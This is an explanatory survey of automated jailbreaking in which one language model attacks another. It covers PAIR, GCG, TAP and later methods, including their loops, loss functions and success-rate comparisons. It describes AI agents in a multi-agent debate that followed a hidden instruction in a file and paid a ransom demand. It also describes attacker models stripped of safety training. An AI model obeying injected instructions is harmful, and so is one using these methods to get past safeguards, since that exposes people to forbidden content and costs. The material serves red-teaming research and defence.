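# Jailbreaking one language model with another: PAIR, its successors and the defences

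## What does it mean for one model to jailbreak another?

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model produce content its safety rules forbid. In a two-model jailbreak, a second language model writes that input. It sends a prompt, reads the reply, and tries a different prompt if the first failed. The best-known procedure of this kind is PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. People who want forbidden content can run such a procedure. The target model's developers can also run it as a form of red teaming, which means attacking a system to find and fix its weaknesses.

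### Safety training and refusals

Large language models learn from internet text, much of it objectionable, and after this training they will reproduce what they learned. Developers therefore train them further to refuse certain requests. This appears to work. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) observed in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that public chatbots do not generate obviously inappropriate content when asked for it directly. But safety training mostly changes when a model withholds information, and the information itself stays in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Deleting it would often make the model less useful, because a model that cannot understand a software exploit cannot help to patch the flaw behind it.

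So a refusal depends on how the model interprets the request. *Jailbreaking Frontier Foundation Models Through Intention Deception* (Wang, Sycara and Xie, 2026) describes the usual training as teaching a boundary between safe and unsafe requests based on what the user intends. That boundary is brittle because a model cannot reliably evaluate intent, especially when the user hides it. A model can therefore refuse a request in one wording and answer it in another.

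*Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "jailbreak" to 2007, when owners of the first iPhone began to remove the manufacturer's restrictions. A related term, prompt injection, refers to instructions hidden in material that a model reads while working for someone else. The two overlap, and authors draw the line between them in different places. The survey *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts an injection as a jailbreak only when it gets past an explicit safety policy, which excludes injections that merely divert an assistant from its task.

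People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) gives the example of "DAN", a prompt widely shared in the early period of public chatbots. Such prompts take effort to write, and developers can often patch them easily once they are known. Developers still have the harder job, because human testers find only the failures they think to look for. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after users provoked it into sending racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. The company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked that one. Manual testing also exposes testers to large amounts of toxic text. An automated search avoids much of this, and developers can rerun it on every new version of a model.

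### The target, the attacker and the judge

Three roles recur in nearly all of this work. The target is the model under attack. The attacker model writes and revises the prompts. The judge, which may be a language model or a simpler classifier, decides whether a reply counts as a jailbreak. Chao and colleagues state the task as a search problem:

find a prompt P such that JUDGE(P, R) = 1, where R is the target's reply to P.

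One round of the search runs as follows. Someone sets a goal, say a document that the target's rules forbid it to write.

1. The attacker model receives the goal, its standing instructions and, from the second round on, a record of the earlier attempts. It returns one candidate prompt.
2. The target receives that prompt and returns a reply. In PAIR it sees nothing else: each prompt reaches it as if from a stranger.
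3. The judge receives the prompt and the reply and returns a verdict, either yes or no or a graded score.
4. If the verdict is no, the prompt, the reply and the verdict join the attacker's record, and the attacker model writes a revised prompt.

The loop stops at the first success or when it reaches the attempt limit. The attacker learns about the target only from that growing record.

Any sufficiently capable model can fill any of the roles, and the attacker need not be the strongest. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) calls its attacker the "investigator" and uses Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters. One of its targets, Gemma 4 31B, is more than three times that size, and the judge, gpt-oss-120b, is larger still.

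An attacker model has usually had safety training of its own, so it may refuse to help break another model. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *ADVERSA*, fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model until it stopped refusing. The operators of J2, a system from the data company Scale AI, instead jailbreak a model first so that it will agree to jailbreak others. The judge presents a separate difficulty, because every success rate depends on the accuracy of its verdicts.

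### Before PAIR

Automated testing with language models began about a year and a half before PAIR. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) already used all three roles: a "red" model that wrote test questions, a target that answered them, and a classifier that flagged offensive answers. The red model and the target both used Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model. The classifier was a much smaller version of Gopher, trained on conversations in which paid workers had tried to provoke chatbots.

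Given only a one-line instruction, the red model produced half a million questions. The classifier flagged the answers to 3.7% of them as offensive, 18,444 in all. Perez and colleagues then trained the red model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each offensive answer it drew out. In the most aggressive setting, its questions succeeded more than 40% of the time, but they became repetitive, and 78% of them contained the word "invisible". A weaker setting kept more variety and roughly matched the human testers in difficulty and diversity.

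The human testers' questions were themselves offensive 36% of the time, compared with at most 19% for the reinforcement-learning versions of the red model and 2.3% for the untrained one. Perez and colleagues took this as a sign that human testers and red models uncover different failures.

This differed from the loop described above. In the main experiments, the red model wrote opening questions in bulk, without reading the answer to one before writing the next. The classifier's verdicts affected the red model only through further training or through successful questions copied into its instructions. The classifier flagged offensive replies of any kind, which is a looser test than whether a target has produced a specific thing it was trained to refuse.

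The other line of work before PAIR dispensed with readable prompts altogether. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and an attacker can treat the choice of tokens as a numerical optimisation problem. Zou and colleagues did so in July 2023 with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). Their method leaves the forbidden request as it is and appends a suffix, a string of tokens that usually looks like gibberish. It searches for the suffix s that minimises

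L(s) = −log p(y | x, s),

where x is the request and y is the opening of a reply that agrees to it. A low value of L means that the target is likely to begin by agreeing, and a model that has begun that way tends to carry on. Tokens are discrete, so the method cannot slide smoothly towards a better suffix. It uses the gradient, a measure of how the loss responds to small changes, to list promising replacements at every position. It then tests a random batch of single-token swaps exactly, keeps the best one and starts again.

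GCG elicited 99 of 100 harmful behaviours on Vicuna, an open model. Zou and colleagues were surprised that suffixes optimised on a few small open models also worked on commercial chatbots. Success rates reached 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only 2.1% on Claude.

GCG requires a lot of computation. Chao and colleagues put its budget at about 256,000 queries for each behaviour, whereas PAIR often needs fewer than twenty. GCG may also fare worse on larger models. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran it on three open models using a standard set of harmful requests, with GPT-4o as the judge. The success rate was 62.6% on a model with half a billion parameters, 39.9% on one with a billion and 4.0% on one with 20 billion. These figures deserve some caution as evidence about size, because the three models came from different developers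 and Tan and colleagues used a smaller search budget than the original to reduce computation.

GCG also needs white-box access, meaning access to the target's weights, because it uses them to compute a gradient. PAIR needs only black-box access, meaning that the attacker can send prompts and read replies, as an ordinary customer of a commercial chatbot can, but cannot see the weights or internal probabilities. The term describes only what the attacker can see of the target. A black-box attacker may still know everything about its own attacker model and retrain it, as Owiredu-Ashley did. Some intermediate methods use a language model to write readable prompts but score them with the target's internal probabilities, so they are not strictly black-box.

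PAIR combined the readable prompts of jailbreaks written by people with the automation of the other two approaches. Its own contribution was to let the attacker model read each reply before writing the next prompt.

### What "deliberation" can mean

People often describe the models in these loops as deliberating, a term that covers at least three arrangements. These differ in which models exchange messages with each other and how much of the exchange the target sees.

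In the simplest arrangement, which PAIR uses, only the attacker model reasons about the attempts, and it does so privately. Along with each new prompt, it writes a short assessment of how the latest attempt went and what to change. The target receives neither these notes nor the earlier attempts.

Another model can act as a critic, giving the attacker model feedback on why an attempt failed or how to revise it. *Into the Gray Zone* (2026) describes an attack called JARGON that uses five model roles. One writes the dialogue and determines when to attack, another produces variants of the request, and a third collects any harmful content in the replies. The remaining two detect refusals and judge success. The system makes up to three separate attempts, using criticism to revise its plan between them. Here too, the target has no access to the discussion.

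The last possibility is a multi-turn attack, in which the attacker model argues with the target itself, and the target responds to the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier answers. Scale AI's J2 plans an approach, holds an adaptive conversation with the target, and then assesses whether it succeeded. Owiredu-Ashley's *ADVERSA* records how far the target complies in each round of such a conversation.

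Real systems combine these approaches. J2 reasons out of the target's view and argues with it directly. JARGON uses critics and also talks to the target for up to four turns in each trial.

No published method appears to be called "two-model deliberation", and the phrase is best read as a description of the whole family of methods. The closest match to the name is the method that Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) present in *Automatic Dialectic Jailbreak*, where two models hold a debate modelled on Hegel's dialectic. An attacker model proposes a jailbreaking strategy, a defender model looks for its flaws and proposes a countermeasure, and the attacker then builds a stronger strategy from the exchange. The targets are two other models, one facing the attack alone and the other facing it together with the defender's countermeasure. A fifth model, the evaluator, scores both.

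Yu and colleagues add an opponent because, they argue, an attacker that optimises only its own score settles on one type of strategy and then fails against a defence designed for that type. The red model that kept using the word "invisible" in 2022 suggests that their worry is fair.

Deliberative alignment is a defence that trains a model to reason about safety before it answers. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) uses PAIR to test it.

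### Attacks on models that debate each other

In JARGON, a group of models attacks a single target. A separate literature covers attacks in which the target is a group. In multi-agent debate, several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own, and then a vote or a coordinating model decides the final answer. Attacks on such systems usually aim to produce a wrong answer, which need not break any safety rule.

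In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) placed one malicious model in a group with three honest ones. They had trained it against a simulation of how the honest models respond to messages. The group's accuracy on a set of difficult exam questions fell from 69% to 25%. The attack was severe, but nobody asked the honest models for anything forbidden, so the figure does not count as a jailbreak success rate.

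The two subjects overlap when someone sends a harmful request to a group of debating models. *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 100 such requests, designed to get past safety training, on five debating copies of GPT-4o and on a single copy. The group's rate of harmful answers was 0.88 times the single copy's, so debate slightly weakened the attack. But debate did not help in one test, where the task was to update an address and a hidden instruction directed the models to a file containing a demand for payment. A single model read the file and changed only the address. In the group, two of the five members at first recommended paying. After one round of debate all five did, and the system sent the money.

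## How does PAIR work, and what did it show?

Chao and colleagues posted their paper in October 2023 and revised it heavily in July 2024. The algorithm stayed the same, but the revision used new test requests, a different attacker model and a different judge, so the two versions report different success rates. The idea for PAIR comes from social engineering, in which a fraudster tries one story, watches the victim's reaction and adjusts the next story.

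### One stream, step by step

A language model does not have one fixed reply to each prompt. It draws the reply one token at a time, and each draw depends on the prompt and on the tokens already written. If a reply R consists of the tokens r₁, …, r_L, the target T produces it with probability

q_T(R | P) = q_T(r₁ | P) × q_T(r₂ | P, r₁) × … × q_T(r_L | P, r₁, …, r_{L−1}).

PAIR searches for a prompt P such that JUDGE(P, R) = 1, where the reply R is a sample from the target model, written R ~ q_T(P) (~ means "drawn from"). PAIR needs only these samples and never uses the probabilities themselves. In the experiments, Chao and colleagues set the target's temperature, which controls how random the samples are, to zero so that a given prompt would always get the same reply. They set the attacker's temperature to one. Nearly all the variety in the search therefore came from the attacker.

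A stream is one independent run of the loop. It starts with an empty history C and lasts at most K rounds. In each round, the attacker A draws a prompt P from q_A(C), the target draws a reply R from q_T(P), and the judge computes the score S = JUDGE(P, R). If the round succeeds, the stream returns P and ends. Otherwise, it adds P, R and S to C. If K rounds pass without a success, the stream returns nothing.

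The target generates its response without C as input, so it cannot use the previous attempts to infer what the user wants. For the same reason, a successful prompt is self-contained, and anyone can paste it into a fresh conversation with the same model or a different one.

The attacker model has a long set of standing instructions that explain its role, the goal, how a successful reply from the target would begin, what the scores mean and how to format its answer, with worked examples. Chao and colleagues wrote several versions, each using a different style of persuasion. The attacker's answer must contain a new prompt and a private note, labelled "improvement", in which it assesses its last attempt. The note lets the attacker reason before writing the prompt, and PAIR succeeded less often without it.

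In the paper's illustration, the attacker tries to get Claude 2, a 2023 model from Anthropic, to write a phishing email. Claude 2 refuses the first prompt. In its note, the attacker records the refusal and proposes a different framing, and the second prompt succeeds.

The judge reads both the prompt and the reply so that it can interpret the reply in context. In the 2023 version, GPT-4 was the judge. It graded each exchange from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a jailbreak. For the revision, Chao and colleagues compared several candidates and chose Llama Guard, an open safety classifier from Meta.

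The judge's score may help the attacker less than PAIR's design suggests. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) ran PAIR with two fixed attacker models and varied the judge. When a separate classifier later checked all of the attacker's prompts, up to 25 for each goal, the success rate hardly changed between judges. Better judges picked out the best prompt more reliably but did not lead the attacker to write better ones.

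### Thirty short streams

PAIR runs N streams in parallel. They all have the same goal, but each keeps its own history, so attempts in one stream don't inform the others. PAIR stops when any stream succeeds or when every stream has used its K rounds, so the target receives at most N × K prompts per goal. The default is 30 streams of 3 rounds, for a maximum of 90 prompts. The 2023 version used 20 streams of 3 rounds, for a maximum of 60.

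The two numbers pull against each other when the budget is fixed. Deep streams give the attacker model more failures to learn from. Many shallow streams give it more fresh starts, and fresh starts add up quickly: if each stream had an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of N streams succeeds would be

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each stream had only a 5% chance of success, at least one of thirty would succeed about 79% of the time. Chao and colleagues chose the shallow design because most of their successes against GPT-3.5 came in the first or second round. At depth 3 the attacker model revises its prompt at most twice, so each stream involves little iterative refinement.

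### Success rates in 2023 and 2024

The 2023 version took its goals from AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests that Zou and colleagues had compiled to test GCG. That list is repetitive, and 24 of its entries ask for bomb-making instructions. Chao and colleagues picked 50 requests that covered its range.

For the revision, they used 100 requests from *JailbreakBench*, a benchmark that several of them had helped to build. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) took 18 of these from AdvBench and 27 from two related collections, and wrote the other 55. The requests fall into ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. Each asks for something different. All of them ask for something a model could produce as text, which some entries in the older lists did not.

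With Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, as the attacker, PAIR found jailbreaks for 88% of these 100 requests on Vicuna, 73% on Gemini Pro, 51% on GPT-3.5 and 48% on GPT-4. The rate was 4% on Llama-2, and 3% and 0% on two Claude models.

Developers replaced all of these target models long ago, and PAIR does far worse on recent ones. In *For Research Purpose Only* (2026), PAIR with its default settings never succeeded against GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), PAIR succeeded in 7.66% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8, using longer streams and an attacker model without safety training.

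Two other measurements from early 2024 show how far the original figures depended on the set-up. JailbreakBench ran PAIR with the same default settings on the same 100 requests but used Llama-3-70B as the judge. In *HarmBench*, a separate group (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 attack methods on 33 models, using a classifier they had trained themselves. The table gives the share of requests for which PAIR produced a jailbreak. The HarmBench column covers its 200 "standard" requests, which come without supporting documents or images.

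| Target | Chao and colleagues, 2023 version (50 requests) | Chao and colleagues, 2024 version (100 requests) | Chao and colleagues, JailbreakBench (same 100) | Mazeika and colleagues, HarmBench (200 requests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 100% | 88% | 69% | 59% |
| GPT-3.5 | 60% | 51% | 71% | 41% |
| GPT-4 | 62% | 48% | 34% | 39% |
| Gemini Pro | not tested | 73% | not tested | 35.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 10% | 4% | 0% | 7.5% |
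| Claude models | 6% and 6% | 3% and 0% | not tested | 2% to 13% |

The models rank in broadly the same order across the results, with Vicuna easy to jailbreak, the OpenAI models in the middle, and Llama-2 and Claude mostly resistant. The individual numbers are much less stable. From the second column of results to the third, the rate rises by 20 points on GPT-3.5 and drops by 14 on GPT-4, so the new judge was not uniformly stricter or more lenient. Some of the change is due to chance, since a rate near 50% has a standard error of about five points with 100 requests. The HarmBench figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also come from particular versions released in November 2023, and OpenAI changed these models often.

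Vicuna's high score is weak evidence of PAIR's effectiveness. Vicuna is a chatbot built on Llama-2 with few safeguards, and in the 2023 experiments it was both attacker and target. In JailbreakBench, a single human-written template posted online succeeded on 90% of the requests to Vicuna, compared with 69% for PAIR. The same template scored 0% on Llama-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

PAIR's results on GPT-3.5 need a different correction, because the model often complied when asked outright. Mazeika and colleagues also tested each harmful request without any attack. These plain requests worked 35% of the time on the standard set for the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, compared with 41% for PAIR. On a further 100 requests that came with supporting text, plain requests did better than PAIR, 62% to 57%, perhaps because a rewritten request can drift away from the original goal. PAIR made a much clearer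 difference on the other targets. It raised the success rate from 7% to 39% on the November version of GPT-4, and from 13.5% to 59% on Vicuna-13B.

Low scores are also ambiguous. Llama-2 refused many requests that it should have answered. JailbreakBench pairs every harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic, and Llama-2 refused more than 60% of the harmless ones, compared with 9% for Vicuna. It also ran with its developer's lengthy default instructions to avoid harmful content, while the GPT models got a single neutral sentence and the Claude models got no instructions. Llama-2 was still vulnerable to other jailbreaks. An attack that combined a carefully tuned template with a random search over added tokens succeeded on 90% of the JailbreakBench requests, where PAIR had failed on all 100. Unlike PAIR, that attack needs some of the target's internal probabilities.

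Mazeika and colleagues point out that the commercial interface for Claude and Gemini included filters that outsiders could not switch off. The rates for these models therefore measure the model and its filters together, and nobody outside the companies could tell how much of the resistance came from the model's training.

### Twenty queries against 256,000

The paper's most striking claim, reflected in its title, was PAIR's efficiency. In the 2023 test, successful attacks took an average of 11.9 queries on Vicuna, 15.6 on GPT-3.5 and 16.6 on GPT-4. GCG tested 512 candidate suffixes at each of 500 steps, for a total of 256,000 queries, more than 20,000 times PAIR's average on Vicuna.

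Part of that gap comes from how Chao and colleagues counted. The PAIR averages include only the requests on which PAIR succeeded. The GCG figure is a fixed allowance, which the method was set to spend whether or not an early suffix would have done. (An appendix to the revised paper lists 5,120 queries for GCG on the same 50 requests. That would still leave PAIR ahead by a factor of about 430.)

Leaving out the failures makes little difference to the average number of queries per jailbreak on an easy target, but a very large difference on a hard one. PAIR succeeded on 31 of the 50 requests to GPT-4. If each of the 19 failures used its full 60 queries, PAIR made about 1,655 queries in total, or 53 per jailbreak. On Claude 2 it succeeded three times, with an average of 17.7 queries per success. Counting the 47 failures the same way raises that average to roughly 960. Somebody who wanted one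 particular document from Claude 2 would probably have used all 60 queries without getting it.

JailbreakBench evidently includes failed attacks in its query averages, since it gives an average of 88 queries on Llama-2, where no attack succeeded. By that measure PAIR still used few queries per request, averaging 34 on Vicuna, 30 on GPT-3.5 and 51 on GPT-4.

A query also means something different in the two methods. For GCG, it is one evaluation of a candidate suffix on a model that attackers run on their own hardware, and many evaluations can be run in a batch. For PAIR, it is a full written reply, which also requires a call to the attacker model and another to the judge. Running time is a fairer comparison. Chao and colleagues reported about five minutes for PAIR and 150 minutes for GCG on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor. PAIR was therefore about 30 times faster, a real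 advantage but a much smaller one than the difference in query counts.

GCG did about as well as PAIR or better at breaking models whose weights the attacker has. In the 2023 test, PAIR succeeded 100% of the time on Vicuna and GCG 98%, but on Llama-2 GCG led by 54% to 10%. GCG also led on both models in HarmBench, by 87% to 59% on Vicuna-13B and 34.5% to 7.5% on Llama-2-7B. But PAIR can directly attack models whose weights are secret, while GCG can only reuse suffixes found on another model. Against GPT-4, PAIR's success rate in JailbreakBench was 34%, compared with 4% for GCG.

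### Transfer to other models

Because each successful prompt stands alone, Chao and colleagues could send it unchanged to other models. An attacker might do this to save queries, or to avoid sending the intended target a long run of failed attempts that the provider could notice. They collected about thirty prompts that had worked on GPT-4, along with those that had worked on Vicuna, and compared them with the suffixes that GCG had found on Vicuna. The table shows the 2023 version's figures for the share of each collection that worked on the new target. PaLM-2 is an older Google model.

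| Source of the prompts | Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM-2 | Llama-2 | Claude 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR on GPT-4 | 60% | 43% | – | 27% | 3% | 0% |
| PAIR on Vicuna | – | 12% | 6% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG on Vicuna | – | 10% | 4% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

The prompts PAIR found on GPT-4 transferred to other models much better than those it found on Vicuna. This is probably because almost any jailbreak works on Vicuna, so a prompt that succeeds there may not be strong enough to work elsewhere. An attacker can therefore benefit from the effort of breaking a well-defended model, because the resulting prompts can also work on other models. However, every transferred prompt failed on Claude.

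Chao and colleagues also concluded that PAIR's prompts transfer more readily than GCG's suffixes. They suggest that a readable prompt exploits weaknesses that many models share because they learned from similar text in similar ways. They may well be right, but the comparison is only modest evidence. PAIR succeeded 12% of the time against GCG's 10% on GPT-3.5, and 6% against 4% on GPT-4. With about 50 prompts in each collection, each of those gaps is one prompt. The gap was wider only on PaLM-2, at nine prompts to three.

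GCG was also at a disadvantage in this comparison. Each suffix was optimised for one request on one model, whereas the much higher transfer rates that Zou and colleagues had reported came from suffixes optimised on several models at once. Chao and colleagues also acknowledge that companies may have patched their chatbots against such suffixes once the GCG paper was public.

### Why a stronger attacker model was not always better

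In the 2023 experiments, the more capable attacker model did not write better attacks. With PaLM-2 as the target, Vicuna succeeded on 72% of the 50 requests and GPT-3.5 on 58%, although GPT-3.5 scored higher on standard benchmarks. In the 2024 version, GPT-3.5 again did worse than an open model, this time Mixtral.

Chao and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5's own safety training limits it as an attacker. A model trained to avoid manipulation and harmful content may hold back when asked to produce them, even if it does not refuse outright. They also considered Llama-2 as the attacker but gave up on it because it was even more cautious, often refusing harmless prompts.

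They also offer a more mundane explanation. The attacker's answer has to follow a strict format, and with an open model the operator can write the first few characters of the answer and cut it off at the right place. This wasn't possible with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI offered only through its commercial interface. GPT-3.5 tended to invent an "improvement" note for the first prompt, when there was nothing yet to improve. The difference between 72% and 58% is also only seven of the 50 requests, and could be due to chance alone.

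GPT-3.5 worked tolerably well in the same test, so someone could run all of PAIR through commercial APIs without owning a GPU.

A much larger experiment has since separated a model's ability as an attacker from its tendency to refuse. Panfilov and colleagues removed the safety training from 22 open models by fine-tuning them on about 1,500 harmful examples, then used them as attackers in more than 600 pairings of attacker and target, with PAIR and three other methods. Once the models no longer refused, their average success rate as attackers rose almost linearly with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models, as expected. The correlation was above 0.84.

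This fits the suspicion about GPT-3.5 but does not prove it, because GPT-3.5 was not among the attackers and the analysis used the best result from the four methods in each pairing. The attackers' success correlated more closely with their scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy than with those in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues speculate that a good attacker draws on the same understanding of people as a human social engineer.

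## What did later methods add to PAIR's loop?

Later systems changed four features of PAIR's loop. PAIR's attacker model writes one revision at a time. Nothing checks that revision before it reaches the target, so an off-topic prompt still uses a query. After a failure, the attacker receives only the target's reply and the judge's score. PAIR's designers also fixed the loop's structure in advance.

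### Several revisions at once

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) two months after PAIR appeared. TAP's attacker writes several revisions of each failed prompt, so the attempts branch into a tree. Before a prompt goes to the target, the judge also checks whether it still asks for the same thing as the original goal.

1. For each prompt at the tip of a branch, the attacker model reads that branch's history and writes b revisions.
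2. The judge compares each revision with the goal, and the program deletes those that have gone off topic.
3. The target replies to each remaining prompt without seeing the history, and the judge scores the replies from 1 to 10. A score of 10 ends the search.
4. If no prompt succeeds, the program keeps the w highest-scoring ones, each with its own history, and starts another round.

Like PAIR, TAP needs only the target's text output. It writes b variations of each prompt, keeps at most w prompts per round, and stops after d rounds if none has succeeded. Mehrotra and colleagues set b = 4, w = 10 and d = 10. PAIR is the special case in which b = 1 and no prompts are deleted.

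They tested both methods on the 50 AdvBench requests that Chao and colleagues picked for PAIR, with Vicuna as the attacker and GPT-4 as the judge. The query figures are averages over all requests, including those where the attack failed.

| Target | PAIR: success | PAIR: queries | TAP: success | TAP: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 94% | 14.7 | 98% | 11.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 60.0 | 4% | 66.4 |
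| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56% | 37.7 | 76% | 23.1 |
| GPT-4 | 60% | 39.6 | 90% | 28.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% | 47.1 | 84% | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 40.3 | 94% | 16.2 |
| PaLM-2 | 86% | 27.6 | 98% | 16.2 |
| Gemini Pro | 81% | 11.3 | 96% | 12.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 55.0 | 60% | 116.2 |

TAP succeeded more often than PAIR on all nine targets and used fewer queries on six of them. But with these settings TAP can send up to 340 prompts per request if the judge never finds one off topic, while PAIR was limited to 60. This difference hardly matters on targets that can be jailbroken in a few queries. On Claude 3 Opus, TAP averaged nearly twice as many queries as PAIR was allowed, so some of its lead there probably comes from a longer search.

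These rates also vary considerably between runs. When Mehrotra and colleagues added Llama Guard to replace harmful replies with refusals, PAIR's success rate on Claude 3 Opus rose from 24% to 48%. Such a filter shouldn't help an attacker, so the rise is probably due to chance, because the attacker writes different prompts each time and 50 requests is a small sample. On GPT-4 with the same filter, TAP still succeeded far more often than PAIR, at 84% to 39%.

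The TAP paper tested each addition by removing it and attacking GPT-4 Turbo again. Without branching, TAP's success rate fell from 84% to 48%, even with 40 runs per request and a single success enough to count. That is close to PAIR's 44%, so the topic check does little for the success rate on its own. Without the topic check, the success rate fell only to 72%, but the average number of queries rose from 22.5 to 55.4. Off-topic prompts waste queries and can fill the ten places in the tree, pushing out more useful prompts.

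Neither test removed the step that keeps the highest-scoring prompts, and there is some reason to doubt that this step helps. *Diversity Helps Jailbreak Large Language Models* (2024) examined TAP's runs and found that the score tends to jump straight from 1 to 10. If nearly every failed prompt scores 1, then choosing the ten best failures is close to random, because TAP breaks ties arbitrarily.

### A critic that compares failed attempts

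*Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) uses GCG's loss to distinguish between failed prompts. This loss is low when the target is likely to begin its reply by agreeing. The target may refuse two prompts in the same words, but the prompt that brought it closer to agreeing has the lower loss.

Their search optimizes the attacker's instructions rather than individual prompts. The attacker model writes 16 prompts from one set of instructions, and the program sorts them by loss. A critic model then reads a sample of the sorted prompts and explains what the better ones seem to have in common. The critic gets the order but not the losses, because the models they used as critics struggled to sort long prompts by the values attached to them. Another model, the refiner, then rewrites the attacker's instructions based on the criticism.

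The critic and refiner produce eight new sets of instructions per round. The program rates each set by the lowest loss among the prompts that set generates, and keeps up to 32 sets in reserve so it can go back to an older one if the new ones are worse. The search runs for 15 rounds.

This method requires the target's token probabilities but not its gradient. It therefore needs less access to the target than GCG does, but many commercial services hide the probabilities too.

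The main test used 50 requests from HarmBench, with HarmBench's classifier as the judge and a manual check of every claimed success. Mixtral was the attacker, critic and refiner, and also the attacker for PAIR and TAP. The last three targets in the table had extra training to resist jailbreaks.

| Target | GCG | PAIR | TAP | Adversarial Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32% | 34% | 48% | 60% |
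| Llama-3-8B | 44% | 66% | 76% | 88% |
| Llama-3-8B-RR | 2% | 22% | 32% | 44% |
| Mistral-7B-v2-RR | 6% | 32% | 40% | 70% |
| R2D2 | 0% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

Adversarial Reasoning matched or beat the other three methods on every target, but it also used far more computation. It allows 240 target replies per request plus 1,920 separate loss calculations, whereas PAIR allows 90 replies by default and neither PAIR nor TAP calculates a loss. The table therefore can't show how much of the gain comes from the critic rather than from the extra computation and the more informative signal.

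PAIR's own results also vary between tests, which makes the methods harder to compare. Its success rate on Llama-2-7B was 34%, compared with 0% to 10% in the earlier tests. On Llama-3-8B, PAIR succeeded 66% of the time with Mixtral as the attacker and 20% with Vicuna, a bigger difference than the one between PAIR and any of its successors in that table. A new method can therefore look much better than PAIR simply because its designers gave PAIR a weak attacker. Adversarial Reasoning did best with Vicuna, succeeding 64% of the time, while TAP fell from 76% with Mixtral to 18%.

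Sabbaghi and colleagues could not compute the loss on closed models, so they ran the search on three open models, using the average of their losses, and then sent every prompt the search had produced to the closed target. This worked for 56% of requests on OpenAI's o1-preview, compared with 16% for PAIR and 20% for TAP. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet it worked for 36%, compared with 20% for PAIR and 28% for TAP. On GPT-4o it did about as well as TAP, at 86% compared with TAP's 88%.

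In this version the critic gets no feedback from the model under attack, and success depends heavily on the number of attempts. When the search used a single open model and only the prompt with the lowest loss was sent, the success rate was at most 14% on o1-preview and 4% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. PAIR did better on both.

### A diagnosis from the reply alone

An attacker without token probabilities can still learn more from a reply than a single score. Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnose Before You Refine*, built a system called JSB that works from text alone. It sends each reply to Jev, an evaluation model that assigns probabilities to a fixed set of answers instead of writing out a verdict. Jev answers four questions in one call: how the reply handles the request, how directly it addresses the goal, how specific it is, and how much of the request it covers. JSB then computes the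 score

m = P_engage × S,

where P_engage is the probability that the reply at least partly attempts the request, and S is its specificity on a scale from 0 to 1. A reply with a 90% probability of being an attempt, but a specificity of only one third, scores 0.3. A vague answer that merely sounds cooperative therefore gets little credit.

In JSB, the attacker model receives the reply, the score converted to PAIR's scale of 1 to 10, and a sentence naming the reply's main shortcoming, such as that the target answered a harmless version of the question. It also receives instructions for its next step. If a stream is improving, the attacker keeps its approach and works on the weaker aspect of the reply. If the stream has stalled, the attacker tries a different approach from a fixed list. Once a stream has tried every approach on the list, it restarts from the most successful conversation in any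 of the six streams, whereas PAIR's streams never share conversations.

With ten queries per request, JSB succeeded on an average of 84.4% of 100 AdvBench requests across five small open models, compared with 72.6% for TAP and 58.8% for PAIR. All three used Mixtral as the attacker, and HarmBench's classifier graded the final replies. JSB's lead over TAP was narrower on some commercial models. On Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, JSB scored 66%, TAP 62% and PAIR 22%. On Claude Haiku 5.5, JSB scored 19%, TAP 15% and PAIR 2%, and with 40 queries JSB reached 31% and TAP 25%.

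The paper's title credits the diagnosis, but the experiments do not isolate its effect, because Tan, Hsu and colleagues did not run JSB without the diagnostic sentence. The ten-query limit also leaves little room for any method to refine its prompts. They set PAIR up as 30 streams of three rounds and looked at only its first ten queries. If every stream took its first turn before any took a second, those ten prompts were all first attempts, with no revisions. Under the same assumption, JSB's six streams could make four revisions in total.

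The methods also used different judges, with GPT-4o-mini scoring attempts for PAIR and TAP, and Jev for JSB. If a method had not met its stopping rule within ten queries, it submitted the attempt its judge had scored highest. A more accurate judge would therefore raise the success rate just by choosing better among the same prompts, as Panfilov and colleagues saw when they varied PAIR's judge.

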